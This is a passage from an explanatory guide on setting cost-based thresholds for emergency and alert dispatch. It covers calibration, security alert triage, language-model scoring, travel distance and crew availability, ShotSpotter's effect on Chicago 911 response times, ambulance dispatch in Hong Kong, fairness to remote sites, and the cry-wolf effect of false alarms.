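A better ranking within a group doesn't rule this out. Flores and colleagues examined a score that predicts deaths in hospital, using the public part of an American intensive care dataset. Its AUC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but its calibration was bad for African American patients and nearly perfect for Caucasian patients. The researchers treat the result as an illustration, because African American patients made up roughly 10% of the data and about 10% of patients died, which left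 too few deaths to generalize from.

Dispatch data has the same problem. With 100 real events a year, splitting them by three sites and four seasons leaves about eight in each group. That is too few for a full reliability table for each group, but a service can still add up the scores in a group and compare the total with the number of real events. If the scores add up to eight, anything from 3 to 14 real events could be due to chance, so a single year's comparison will catch only large errors. A service will usually do better to check sites, seasons, languages and sensors one at a time and pool several years.

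### Calibrated scores in security alert triage

Security operations centres, where analysts sort alerts about possible cyberattacks, face a decision similar to a dispatch gate's. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated it with a public benchmark of network traffic, treating each record as an alert to escalate or close. They set the penalty for a missed attack at 10 and for a false alarm at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. This assigns no penalty to a correct escalation, so the 10 has to be the harm from a missed attack minus the analyst's time saved by not escalating it.

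They trained two models, a logistic regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), and applied three rules to each. The baseline escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 50%. The "misaligned" rule required a raw score of 70%, to represent analysts who trust only high confidence. The "aligned" rule applied the 0.0909 threshold to calibrated scores, using Platt scaling for the logistic regression and isotonic regression for the random forest.

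| Model | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

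The aligned rule cut the total cost by 83% for the logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, but produced several thousand more false alarms. This is good evidence against leaving a threshold at 50% when misses cost ten times as much as false alarms, but weak evidence for calibration, because the aligned rule changed the scores and the threshold together. The study did not test the 0.0909 threshold on raw scores, so the lower threshold could account for most of the gain. It also did not compare the rules with escalating every alert.

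The aligned rule also escalated any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, as a safeguard for uncertain cases. This can't have made any difference, since all those alerts were already far above the threshold. The misaligned rule had a slightly lower cost than the baseline for the random forest, so the evidence that it does harm comes only from the other model.

No analysts took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a trial with 40 people, 15 of them practitioners, but left it for future work, so it is still unknown whether people would follow a recommendation to escalate at 9%.

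### When a language model supplies the score

If a centre gives a language model the details of a call and asks whether to send someone, the model applies a threshold that nobody chose. In the triage study, a consumer health chatbot caught only 48% of emergencies, with false alarms on about 10% of the other cases. Other models, also given no instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms on 12% to 28%.

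Stating in the prompt how much worse one error is than another helps some models. When Yamin and colleagues described a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, the small model reported to be behind the chatbot caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no more false alarms. But small models that answered without reasoning first hardly responded to this information, and others adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

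*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) later tested this on models small enough for a centre to run on its own hardware. The researchers took 200 cases from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. They first asked six open models for a probability from the evidence alone. They then presented the same evidence with costs for each kind of error, in eight wordings, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

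When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Larger models were barely better. The probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation when the models were shown the costs, although the evidence hadn't changed. A gate using these probabilities would count the costs twice, once in the score and again in the threshold. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger ones.

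The researchers then trained the models further on examples that paired each model's own probability with the decision that followed from it. After this training, the same three models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wordings when they reasoned step by step. The trained models still made errors when the costs were presented in unfamiliar ways, and on some of these presentations three of them did worse than before training. The training also taught models to notice when a cost was missing. Before it, models that answered directly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases, compared with 85% to 99.7% afterward.

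This work measures whether decisions agree with stated probabilities, not whether the probabilities are right. A model that gives a probability of 20% when the true figure is 2%, and then acts correctly on 20%, passes the test. An earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found that in four sets of medical cases, a model's decision carried information about the true diagnosis that its stated probability did not. The gap was small for the strongest models, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove it.

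It is safer to ask the language model only for a probability, without mentioning costs or crews, and to apply the threshold in ordinary software. The centre can then build a reliability table from the answers, correct them like any other score, and change C or B without changing the prompt. It should rebuild the table whenever the supplier updates the model.

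## Letting the threshold vary with travel cost and crew availability

Even with calibrated scores, a single threshold for both the 10 km site and the 150 km site will be wrong for at least one of them.

### Why distance counts twice

Distance raises the threshold in two ways, because C grows and B shrinks. The table separates the two effects for the invented example.

| Distance to site | C | B | Threshold if B stayed at 8,000 | Threshold with B falling |
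|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 480 | 8,000 | 6% | 6% |
| 50 km | 800 | 6,400 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 150 km | 1,600 | 3,200 | 20% | 50% |

A service that counts only the extra fuel and wages will set the threshold at the farthest site to 20%. Answering a case that scores 30% there costs 1,600 and prevents an average loss of 960, so the service loses an average of 640 on each such case.

If both trends continued past 150 km, C and B would meet at about 190 km, and no score would justify a trip beyond that distance.

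### Estimating the two curves

C is easier to estimate. A service can plot the full cost of past trips in its dispatch log against the hours the crew was away, including work at the site, the drive back and any refuelling. Hours are a better guide than kilometres because rush-hour traffic can double the time for the same distance. The simplest fit is a fixed amount plus a rate per hour, the same form as the 400 plus 8 per kilometre in the example.

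Estimating B requires finding first how arrival time depends on distance, and then how much damage a crew can still prevent at each arrival time. The first step may require cleaning the records. Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026), in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, wanted ambulance driving times in Hong Kong, but their records ran from the emergency call to the start of resuscitation. They estimated the driving time by subtracting each depot's typical preparation time and 1.90 seconds for every floor of the building.

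For the second step, they cite a model in which about 49% of cardiac arrest patients survive with immediate resuscitation and about 22% survive after a four-minute delay. If B is measured by survival, it falls by more than half in four minutes. A slow water leak might do almost no extra damage in that time, so a service needs a separate curve for each kind of event.

Crews may hurry to the worst incidents, so it is fairer to compare early and late arrivals using cases in which the nearest crew happened to be out on another job. In those cases, the delay depends less on how serious the incident was.

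### When distance is a reason to leave early

The C/B rule compares sending a crew now with never sending one. Often the gate can also wait for another reading, and in that case a longer distance can be a reason to send the crew sooner.

Suppose a tank will overflow five hours after a genuine alarm, and a crew that arrives in time prevents the whole loss of 8,000. If the tank is 10 km away, the crew can wait more than four hours for better readings, so it has no reason to leave on a score of 30%. If the tank is at the end of a 150 km track that takes nearly five hours to drive, the crew has to leave immediately or not at all. With the dispatch cost C at 1,600, the threshold is 1,600/8,000, or 20%, so the crew should go on the same 30% score.

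Slow travel lowers the confidence needed to send a crew before the evidence is complete, if waiting would lose most of the benefit. But it doesn't make the trip cheaper, so leaving immediately may still not be worthwhile if much of the damage happens during the drive, as at the 150 km site in the main example.

### Putting a price on the crew's absence

A crew at one site can't respond to another. The shadow price of a crew's time is the expected loss elsewhere from keeping the crew occupied for one more hour.

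In the example, the cost of 1,600 for the farthest site includes an allowance for ordinary risk at the other two. Suppose that on a dry, windy day there is one more event elsewhere every 100 hours than the allowance assumes, and that a crew waiting at base would gain 8,000 by responding to each, after the cost of reaching it. The crew's absence then costs an extra 0.01 × 8,000, or 80, per hour. A four-hour trip costs 320 more, which raises C to 1,920 and the threshold to 60%.

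The next table shows what happens at higher rates, with trips of one, two and four hours to the three sites.

| Extra events per hour | Price per hour | Threshold at 10 km | Threshold at 50 km | Threshold at 150 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 7% | 15% | 60% |
| 0.03 | 240 | 9% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 400 | 11% | 25% | 100% |

At the highest rate, a trip to the farthest site is barely worthwhile even when the event is certain. The threshold at the nearest site changes very little, because the crew returns within an hour.

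The charge for a trip also depends on how many other crews are free. With a second crew at base, another event goes unanswered only if two arrive during the same four hours. At 0.01 events an hour, the probability of that is about 0.08%, and the charge falls from 320 to about 6. The same score at the same site may therefore justify sending the first of two free crews but not the last one.

These figures assume that an event gets no help at all while the crew is away. If the crew could return in time to prevent half the harm, the expected loss from its absence would also halve. A service can estimate this loss from its own log, by hour of the week and number of free crews, and have the gate look it up. It should then remove from C any general allowance for crew absence, to avoid counting the same risk twice.

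### What gunshot alerts did to other calls in Chicago

Chicago's experience with gunshot detection shows how large this burden can be. SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect possible gunfire. Software classifies and locates each sound, a SoundThinking reviewer screens it, and the police then send officers. Between January 2017 and May 2018, Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts. Alerts had the same priority as life-threatening 911 calls, and the same officers answered both.

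In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used the gradual installation to measure the system's effect on other callers, comparing changes in response times between districts that received it and districts that didn't have it. For 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

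In an August 2024 draft covering 2016 to 2022, Topper and Ferrazares estimated that dispatch was delayed by about one minute, compared with an average dispatch time of five minutes, and arrival by nearly two minutes, compared with an average of 13. Police answered about 70 alerts a day across the city, with a little over three officers spending about 20 minutes at each scene, for a total of roughly 75 officer-hours a day.

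The delays were greatest when officers were scarce, as expected from a shadow price. Dispatch was 27% slower when a district's staffing was below the median and 14% slower when it was above. The effect on arrival times was close to zero between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were fewer alerts, and nearly three minutes in the evening.

The draft also reports that each extra alert in a district was associated with arrivals 8 seconds later on average that day. A district sent officers to about 73 high-priority 911 calls a day, so that comes to about ten minutes of added waiting per alert. A gate based only on the alert itself would miss this delay, because it was spread over dozens of callers.

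The evidence has weaknesses. About 45% of arrival times are missing, probably because officers didn't report them, so the dispatch delay is the more reliable result. The city also installed the system first in the districts with the most gun violence, although response times showed little sign of diverging beforehand. When the researchers removed the districts that never received the system, the estimates stayed positive but no longer matched the main findings. They attribute this to losing about half the sample.

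Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After ShotSpotter* reports that responses to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster in the police beats that had sensors, roughly twice the improvement in other beats. The period was the six months after the shutdown, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). Because response times improved in the other beats too, the shutdown probably can't explain the whole 4.2 minutes.

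SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that this analysis had no peer review, no methodology document and no adjustment for the seasons. Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, acknowledged that he hadn't meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026), but he defended measuring all emergency calls instead of only reports of shots. Comparing police beats removes seasonal changes that affect the whole city equally, but not those that are stronger in the neighbourhoods that had sensors. The study of the installation is better evidence, because it covers several years and controls for the date and hour of each call.

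Supporters of ShotSpotter point to faster police responses. WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024) reports police figures showing that officers responded more than two minutes faster to an alert alone than to an alert accompanied by a 911 call. South Side Weekly found that this advantage had shrunk to 70 seconds in early 2024. It also cites a 2023 study, based on patrol cars' GPS positions, that found a difference of only about ten seconds. In Fayetteville, Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) found notably faster dispatch and arrival after alerts than after 911 calls alone, but also many more notifications.

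Police can respond faster to gunfire while responding more slowly to everyone else. The faster responses count toward B and the slower ones toward C, and a city needs both to decide which alerts deserve an immediate response. It also needs to record the time officers spend on alerts. New York's police department did not track this time or its staff costs, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*.

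### When to send a second ambulance in Hong Kong

Lin and colleagues worked with Hong Kong's fire department on deciding whether to send a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest, from another depot, in case traffic delays the first. The event is not in doubt, and one ambulance always goes.

Their system, IDEAL, expresses its threshold in seconds. The threshold is the time saving that would justify making another ambulance unavailable:

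threshold in seconds = cost of tying up the ambulance ÷ increase in the patient's risk per second of delay

Both quantities use the same measure of medical risk. In the survival model above, a four-minute delay lowers survival by 27 percentage points, or about 0.11 points per second. The threshold is the same shadow price, with the benefit measured in time. If tying up another ambulance did harm equal to one percentage point of survival, the threshold would be about 9 seconds. If the harm doubled on a busy evening, the threshold would be about 18 seconds.

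The system then estimates how much time a second ambulance could save. A model trained on past trips predicts the travel time on each stretch of road from its characteristics, the weather, the date and the hour. The system builds a set of plausible traffic scenarios around this prediction, with a wider range in conditions where the model has underestimated travel times. Similar roads slow down together in these scenarios, so a second ambulance on a similar route offers little protection against delay. The system looks for the scenario in which an ambulance on another route would beat the first by the most time. IDEAL sends a second ambulance if this lead, called the optimistic time gap, exceeds the threshold.

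A simulated call on 30 January 2025 shows why a single travel-time prediction can be inadequate. Google initially estimated 712 seconds from the Morrison Hill depot and 802 from Mount Davis. As traffic changed during the simulated trips, the ambulance from Morrison Hill took 932 seconds and the one from Mount Davis took 792.

The fire department supplied 72,157 cardiac arrest records from 2014 to 2023. The researchers restricted these to two depots in the northwest of Hong Kong Island, removed unsuitable cases, and trained the model on 1,781 records. They then replayed 1,160 calls from historical locations using live Google traffic estimates. The four comparison policies were to use the depot assigned to the area, use the depot with the shorter Google estimate, always send from both depots, and send a second ambulance only when Google's optimistic and pessimistic estimates overlapped enough.

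The next table shows how much slower each policy was than the fastest route simulated for the same call.

| Policy | Extra ambulances sent | Average delay (seconds) | Average delay in the worst 5% of calls (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot assigned to the area | 0% | 59.6 | 324.1 |
| Depot with the shorter Google estimate | 0% | 5.2 | 79.8 |
| Second ambulance chosen from Google's ranges | 50% | 3.5 | 62.8 |
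| IDEAL | 50% | 2.5 | 43.3 |
| Google routes from both depots every time | 100% | 3.4 | 60.9 |
| IDEAL with a second ambulance every time | 100% | 1.0 | 20.5 |

IDEAL did better with 50% more ambulances than the Google-based policy did with twice as many. With 48.7% more ambulances, it matched the fastest simulated route on 88.8% of calls, compared with 88.4% for sending from both depots every time. In Sha Tin, a district with different roads and depots, it outperformed the best Google policy with 12.6% more ambulances, even though the researchers did not retrain the model.

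The largest improvement in the table, though, comes from choosing the first ambulance by live traffic instead of by area, which cuts the average delay by 54 seconds and needs no extra ambulances. Adding IDEAL's selective second ambulance cuts the average delay by another 2.7 seconds. Only half the calls get a second ambulance, so each one sent saves about 5 seconds on average, although the benefit is much larger in the worst cases.

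All the travel times were simulated. As each ambulance moved, the program requested a new Google estimate and treated the predicted time for the next stretch of road as the actual time. The study also measured capacity only by the number of ambulances sent, so no later patient in the simulation waited because an ambulance was away. The results therefore don't show what the threshold should be.

Setting the threshold directly from the formula will send a second ambulance too often if the aim is to do the most good on average. The formula compares the optimistic gap, which is the largest plausible time saving, with the certain loss from tying up an ambulance. A dispatch centre would need to use the average saving instead, or raise the threshold after testing how much time the extra ambulances save.

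### When there are only a few trips left

A crew that returns to base can go out again, but some services can make only a fixed number of trips. A helicopter may have a limited number of flight hours for the season. Each flight uses fuel as well as hours that could be put to better use later.

*A Flight Decision Tool for DC3* (Small, Bose and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem for a research aircraft in a weather study. Two days remain, with enough flight hours for one flight. The probability of suitable weather is 50% in Colorado, 30% in Oklahoma and 75% in Alabama. The team already has two successful days in Colorado, none in Oklahoma and four in Alabama. It can fly to one of the sites today or wait until tomorrow.

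The presentation leaves the choice open, and the researchers had not yet asked the investigators what they valued. Suppose another day in Alabama is worth 1, another in Colorado 1.4, and a first day in Oklahoma 3. The expected values are then 0.75, 0.7 and 0.9, so Oklahoma is the best choice today despite having the worst odds. The team should fly today if it expects tomorrow's best option to be worth 0.8 on average, but wait if it expects 1.0.

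The number of days left changes the threshold. Suppose fuel is free, and each day's best prospect is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. A team with one flight should fly for any prospect on the last day, because an unused flight is worth nothing. The day before, it should fly only for a prospect worth more than 0.5, the average it can expect from waiting. With three days left the threshold is 0.625, and with four it is about 0.70. A team with as many flights as days left should fly every day.

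A dispatch service can do the equivalent by adding the expected value of saving the trip for later to C. This value falls as the end of the season approaches or when more trips become available. A service that rations its flight hours too strictly will end the season with unused hours, having withheld help from people who needed it.

### Fairness to remote places

A rule that reduces total loss will miss more real events in remote places. In the 10,000 invented cases, with repaired scores, a threshold of about 22% misses 40 of the 100 real events. A 10 km site with a threshold of 6% would miss fewer, and a 150 km site with a threshold of 50% would miss more. Residents at the 150 km site already wait longer for a crew, and the higher threshold also makes them less likely to get one.

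Residents far from the base can reasonably object that this difference depends partly on where someone chose to put the crew's base, which the C/B rule treats as fixed. Residents near the base can reply that sending the crew on a long trip on weak evidence leaves them without cover. The service can narrow the gap in several ways, but each has a drawback.

One option is to set a minimum level of service by capping the threshold. Suppose the cap is 25%, and 20 more cases a year at the 150 km site qualify as a result, with an average score of 37.5%. The extra trips cost 32,000 and prevent losses of 24,000, so the cap costs a net 8,000 a year. Crews reach seven or eight more real events, at a net cost of about 1,070 each. The cost is higher in busy hours, when a crew's absence is more expensive.

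Moving a crew closer reduces late arrivals and lowers the threshold. A second crew stationed 10 km from the remote site would raise the net value of reaching each real event there from 1,600 to 7,520. If the crew cost 300,000 a year, it would need about 51 real events a year to pay for itself, before counting empty trips. It would need fewer if the gate had been missing many of those events, or if the crew also covered other areas. Moving the only crew avoids a second payroll, but people near the old base would wait longer. That may be sensible for a fire season but hard to justify for a whole year.

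A cheaper first response can also lower the threshold. If trained volunteers near the site cost 100 to call out and prevent an average loss of 1,000 at a real event, they should go whenever the score exceeds 10%, and the main crew can stay at base. But the volunteers prevent less than a third of the loss that the crew would, and local residents take on work and risk that professionals handle nearer the base. A drone may show whether the event is real but prevent little of the damage.

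The public can also decide to ignore distance, as many postal services do when they charge the same for every domestic letter. With a 6% threshold everywhere, answering a case that scores 10% at the 150 km site costs 1,600, prevents an average loss of 320, and takes the crew away for four hours. A higher common threshold avoids some of these trips but also withholds useful ones near the base. At 50%, the gate would hold a case scoring 40% at the 10 km site, although sending a crew there would cost 480 and prevent an average loss of 3,200.

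Using the same threshold everywhere doesn't protect people equally, because a crew that drives 150 km arrives after much of the damage has happened. If equal protection is the aim, the money spent on long drives may be better spent on a crew or volunteers nearby.

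## How false alarms change the behaviour of the people who respond

People who have dealt with many false alarms may respond to the next alert slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Hospital researchers use the related term alarm fatigue when staff become desensitised because alarms sound so often. The thresholds so far don't account for these effects, because they are based on the assumption that someone acts on every alert.

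### How a lower threshold can increase misses

Suppose a site has 100 real events a year, and dispatchers decide whether to act on each alert.

| Setting | Real events flagged | Alerts acted on | Real events that get a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Looser | 90% | 75% | 67.5% |

The looser setting flags ten more real events, but it also produces more false alarms, which make dispatchers less willing to act. The number of real events that get no response rises from 24 to between 32 and 33. To match the tighter setting, dispatchers would have to act on more than 84% of the looser setting's alerts.

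A supplier's test on recordings would show only the improvement from 80% to 90%, because dispatchers don't respond to the alerts in such a test. The example assumes that dispatchers ignore real and false alerts equally often. If they can tell some real alerts from false ones, they will miss fewer real events than in the example.

### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on an alert. Reliance means trusting the system when it is silent and getting on with other work. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give people a reason to doubt alerts, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they give people a reason to doubt silence.

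Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge went out of range. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm prone to false alarms and one had an alarm prone to misses. There were 80 half-minute trials, 40 of them with a fault. The alarm prone to false alarms caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The alarm prone to misses never sounded falsely but missed 32 faults.

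Students who had frequent false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alarm. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to notice a fault. Those who had frequent false alarms still responded to 93% of real alarms, so most of the harm was delay. They were probably slower because they checked the gauge first.

Misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm often missed faults responded to its rare alerts as fast as those with a perfect alarm, and they caught about 95% of the faults it missed by watching the gauge themselves. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a fault had no reason to watch the gauge when it was silent, but they kept watching it, and their tracking was worse than that of students with a perfect alarm. Similarly, a dispatcher who keeps checking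 quiet sites has less time for callers. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could reduce trust in the whole system.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a different pattern among student pilots using a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but performed better on the simulated flying task. A service therefore can't assume that false alarms always disrupt other work more than misses do.

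### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. This share varies between places, so researchers can look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false alarm shares, using data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after controlling for other factors. However, casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings.

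In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a real tornado warning, what they had done in response. For each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken protective action were about 2% lower, so a 10-point difference corresponds to odds about 18% lower.

The residents had little idea what the ratio was. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. A ratio that people don't perceive seems unlikely to change their behaviour, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge significant caution.

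*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, but people guessed 39%. The actual ratio did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. A rough calculation from the published results suggests the surveys were large enough to detect an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues measured, so chance is unlikely to explain why the studies disagree.

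Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. When asked how they would respond to future warnings after a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, and 44% said they would be more critical. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude, but no more anger, after a false alarm than during a warning. These findings rely on people's own accounts, which may be more flattering than their behaviour. Lim and colleagues also cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which lowering the false alarm ratio made no significant difference to compliance with winter weather warnings.

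### Air traffic controllers and hospital staff

Professionals can work with many false alarms without responding less to real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 alerts at five US facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded. Five facilities are too few to rule out a small effect, although the data come from controllers handling real aircraft.

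The evidence from hospitals is mixed. For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues collected 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded about every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less serious ones. By the study's estimates, 100 more alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for the most serious alarms and about 21 seconds to the median for less serious ones.

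Several of the 20 staff interviewed described ignoring alarms when busy, and one nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. But the study couldn't distinguish true alarms from false ones. Staff also get more alarms and have less time to answer them during busy hours, so the delays may reflect workload more than distrust.

Nurses report in surveys that alarm fatigue is a serious problem, but the surveys reveal less about its cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. Kwon and Kim (2026), in *Alarm Fatigue and Nursing Performance Among Hospital Nurses in South Korea*, found that nurses with more alarm fatigue had higher stress and lower performance. The study measured everything at one time, so overwork could explain the fatigue, the stress and the lower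 performance. If exposure alone caused alarm fatigue, nurses who worked more days should have more of it. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but only 70 nurses took part.

### Why the findings differ

One likely reason is how easily people can check an alert. Air traffic controllers can often see a conflict developing on radar before the alert. The students' gauge took effort to read, so checking it slowed them down. A dispatcher with a live camera is more like the controllers, while one who sees only a score is more like the students.

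The studies also differ in how often people experience false alarms and whether they learn that the alarms were false. The students could get 32 false alarms in about 40 minutes, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had responded correctly. The counties in the southeastern surveys had an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and nobody officially tells residents when a warning was false. Dispatch crews are more like the students, because they learn that an alarm was false when they drive to the site and find nothing there.

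The seriousness of the alarm probably matters too. In the Swedish hospitals, staff confirmed the most serious alarms almost as quickly when there were many other alarms as when there were few. A crew might likewise keep responding quickly to a reported cardiac arrest but become slower to answer an ambiguous sensor alert.

These differences suggest that the cry-wolf effect will be strongest where alerts all look alike, crews learn about every false alarm, and nobody can check an alert quickly. But none of these studies tested dispatch crews. In the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial, dispatchers did not act on some of the model's alerts, but earlier false alarms may not have been the reason.

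### Graded alerts

A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, shows how likely an event is to be real. With repaired scores, the gate could split the 382 alerts that the original threshold produces in the invented 10,000 cases into 159 strong ones, of which 38% are real, and 223 weak ones, of which 11% are real. Dispatchers who became sceptical of weak alerts would have less reason to doubt strong ones than if all alerts looked the same.

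The weak alerts still include 25 of the 85 real events that the gate flags, and at the 10 km site every weak alert is worth a run. If dispatchers take "weak" to mean they can do nothing, the grading will cause them to miss real events. Each grade therefore needs a stated action as well as a label.

The evidence for graded alerts is mixed. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) report that in earlier research people distinguished true alerts from false ones better with three-stage alarms than with ordinary alarms set to a low threshold. They also warn that with a fourth stage, people could simplify the task by treating two stages alike. The experiment with student pilots found no advantage for a three-level alert over a two-level one. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, participants could check whether an alarm was valid, and graded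 alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones when checking became more burdensome.

### Telling people why an alarm was false

When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, and 35% described a warning without good cause. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the usual statistics misrepresent forecasters' abilities, and proposes counting close calls separately. A dispatch service could likewise keep a separate count of events that ended just before the crew arrived.

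Explaining what caused a false alarm might preserve trust. A crew told "the pump's vibration set off the sensor, and we have moved it" has less reason to doubt the next alert than one told only "false alarm". The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness can reduce scepticism about both a warning and the agency that issued it.

There is little direct evidence that teaching people how alerts work keeps them vigilant after false alarms. *VigiFlood* (2020) describes a game that teaches people how flood alerts work. Before playing, about 18% of respondents said they became less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert. The share who said they would always be vigilant rose from 58.82% before the game to 67.65% afterwards. These percentages fit a sample of 34 people, which would mean that only three more people gave that answer after playing.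 The respondents were also reporting intentions, and many had recently lived through a flood.

### Limiting the number of alerts

Dispatchers' attention is limited, as crews' time is, so a service can also cap the number of alerts per shift. But a simple cap is risky. With a limit of ten, the eleventh alert on a stormy night could score 90% and never reach a dispatcher. It is safer to set the threshold so that the expected number of alerts stays within the limit, and to let very high scores through even after the limit is reached.

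The evidence for a cap is indirect, because hospitals have mostly tried to remove unnecessary alarms instead. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports that programmes combining personalised alarm settings, better teamwork and changes to the workplace were effective, but because the measures were combined, it is unclear which of them helped. Johansson and colleagues cite reductions of 9% to 50% in heart-monitor alarms from adjusting thresholds and preparing patients' skin so that the electrodes work properly.

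About 85% of the Swedish alarms were technical, meaning the monitor couldn't get a reading, often because of a loose sensor. A dispatch service with similar faults could send them to a maintenance queue, which would reduce the number of alerts without hiding any that suggest a real event.

### Adding the effect to the threshold

If false alarms make people less likely to act on later alerts, each one costs more than the wasted run. Let K be this extra loss per false alarm. The threshold becomes

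threshold = (C + K) ÷ (B + K)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the harm that armed officers can do at a false alarm.

K can be estimated from the tighter and looser settings. Suppose that at the 10 km site the tighter setting produces 200 false alarms a year and the looser one 300. The looser setting adds 110 alerts, of which 10, or 9%, are real. That is above the 6% threshold, so the change looks worthwhile if dispatchers keep acting on 95% of alerts.

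Instead, the share they act on falls by 20 percentage points. This has two effects:

- 18 of the 90 flagged events lose a response worth 7,520 each after the cost of the run, for a total loss of 135,360.
- Dispatchers avoid 60 wasted runs at 480 each, saving 28,800.

The net loss is 106,560, or about 1,066 for each of the 100 extra false alarms. With K at 1,066, the threshold rises to 17%, and the extra alerts as a group are no longer worth sending. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the fall in compliance.

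| Fall in share of alerts acted on | K | Threshold at 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6% |
| 2 points | 107 | 7% |
| 5 points | 266 | 9% |
| 20 points | 1,066 | 17% |

The looser setting roughly breaks even if compliance falls by 5 points.

Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, put compliance into the threshold in a different way. In their model, an authority should order an evacuation when the probability of a threat exceeds

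(r × w + c) ÷ (r × (1 − p) × d)

Here r is the probability that a person obeys, w is the cost of that person leaving, c is the cost of giving the order, d is the harm from a real threat, and p is the chance of suffering that harm despite leaving. The threshold rises as r falls, because the authority incurs c even if people ignore the order. In dispatch, most of the cost arises only when a crew goes, so low compliance by itself has little effect on the threshold. Each false alarm also reduces later compliance, which matters more.

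The model also supports investing in better evidence. In an example with invented costs, people obey only some of the time when the detector is 80% accurate, because the authority sometimes orders an evacuation even without a threat signal. At 90% accuracy, the authority gives the order only after a threat signal, and everyone obeys.

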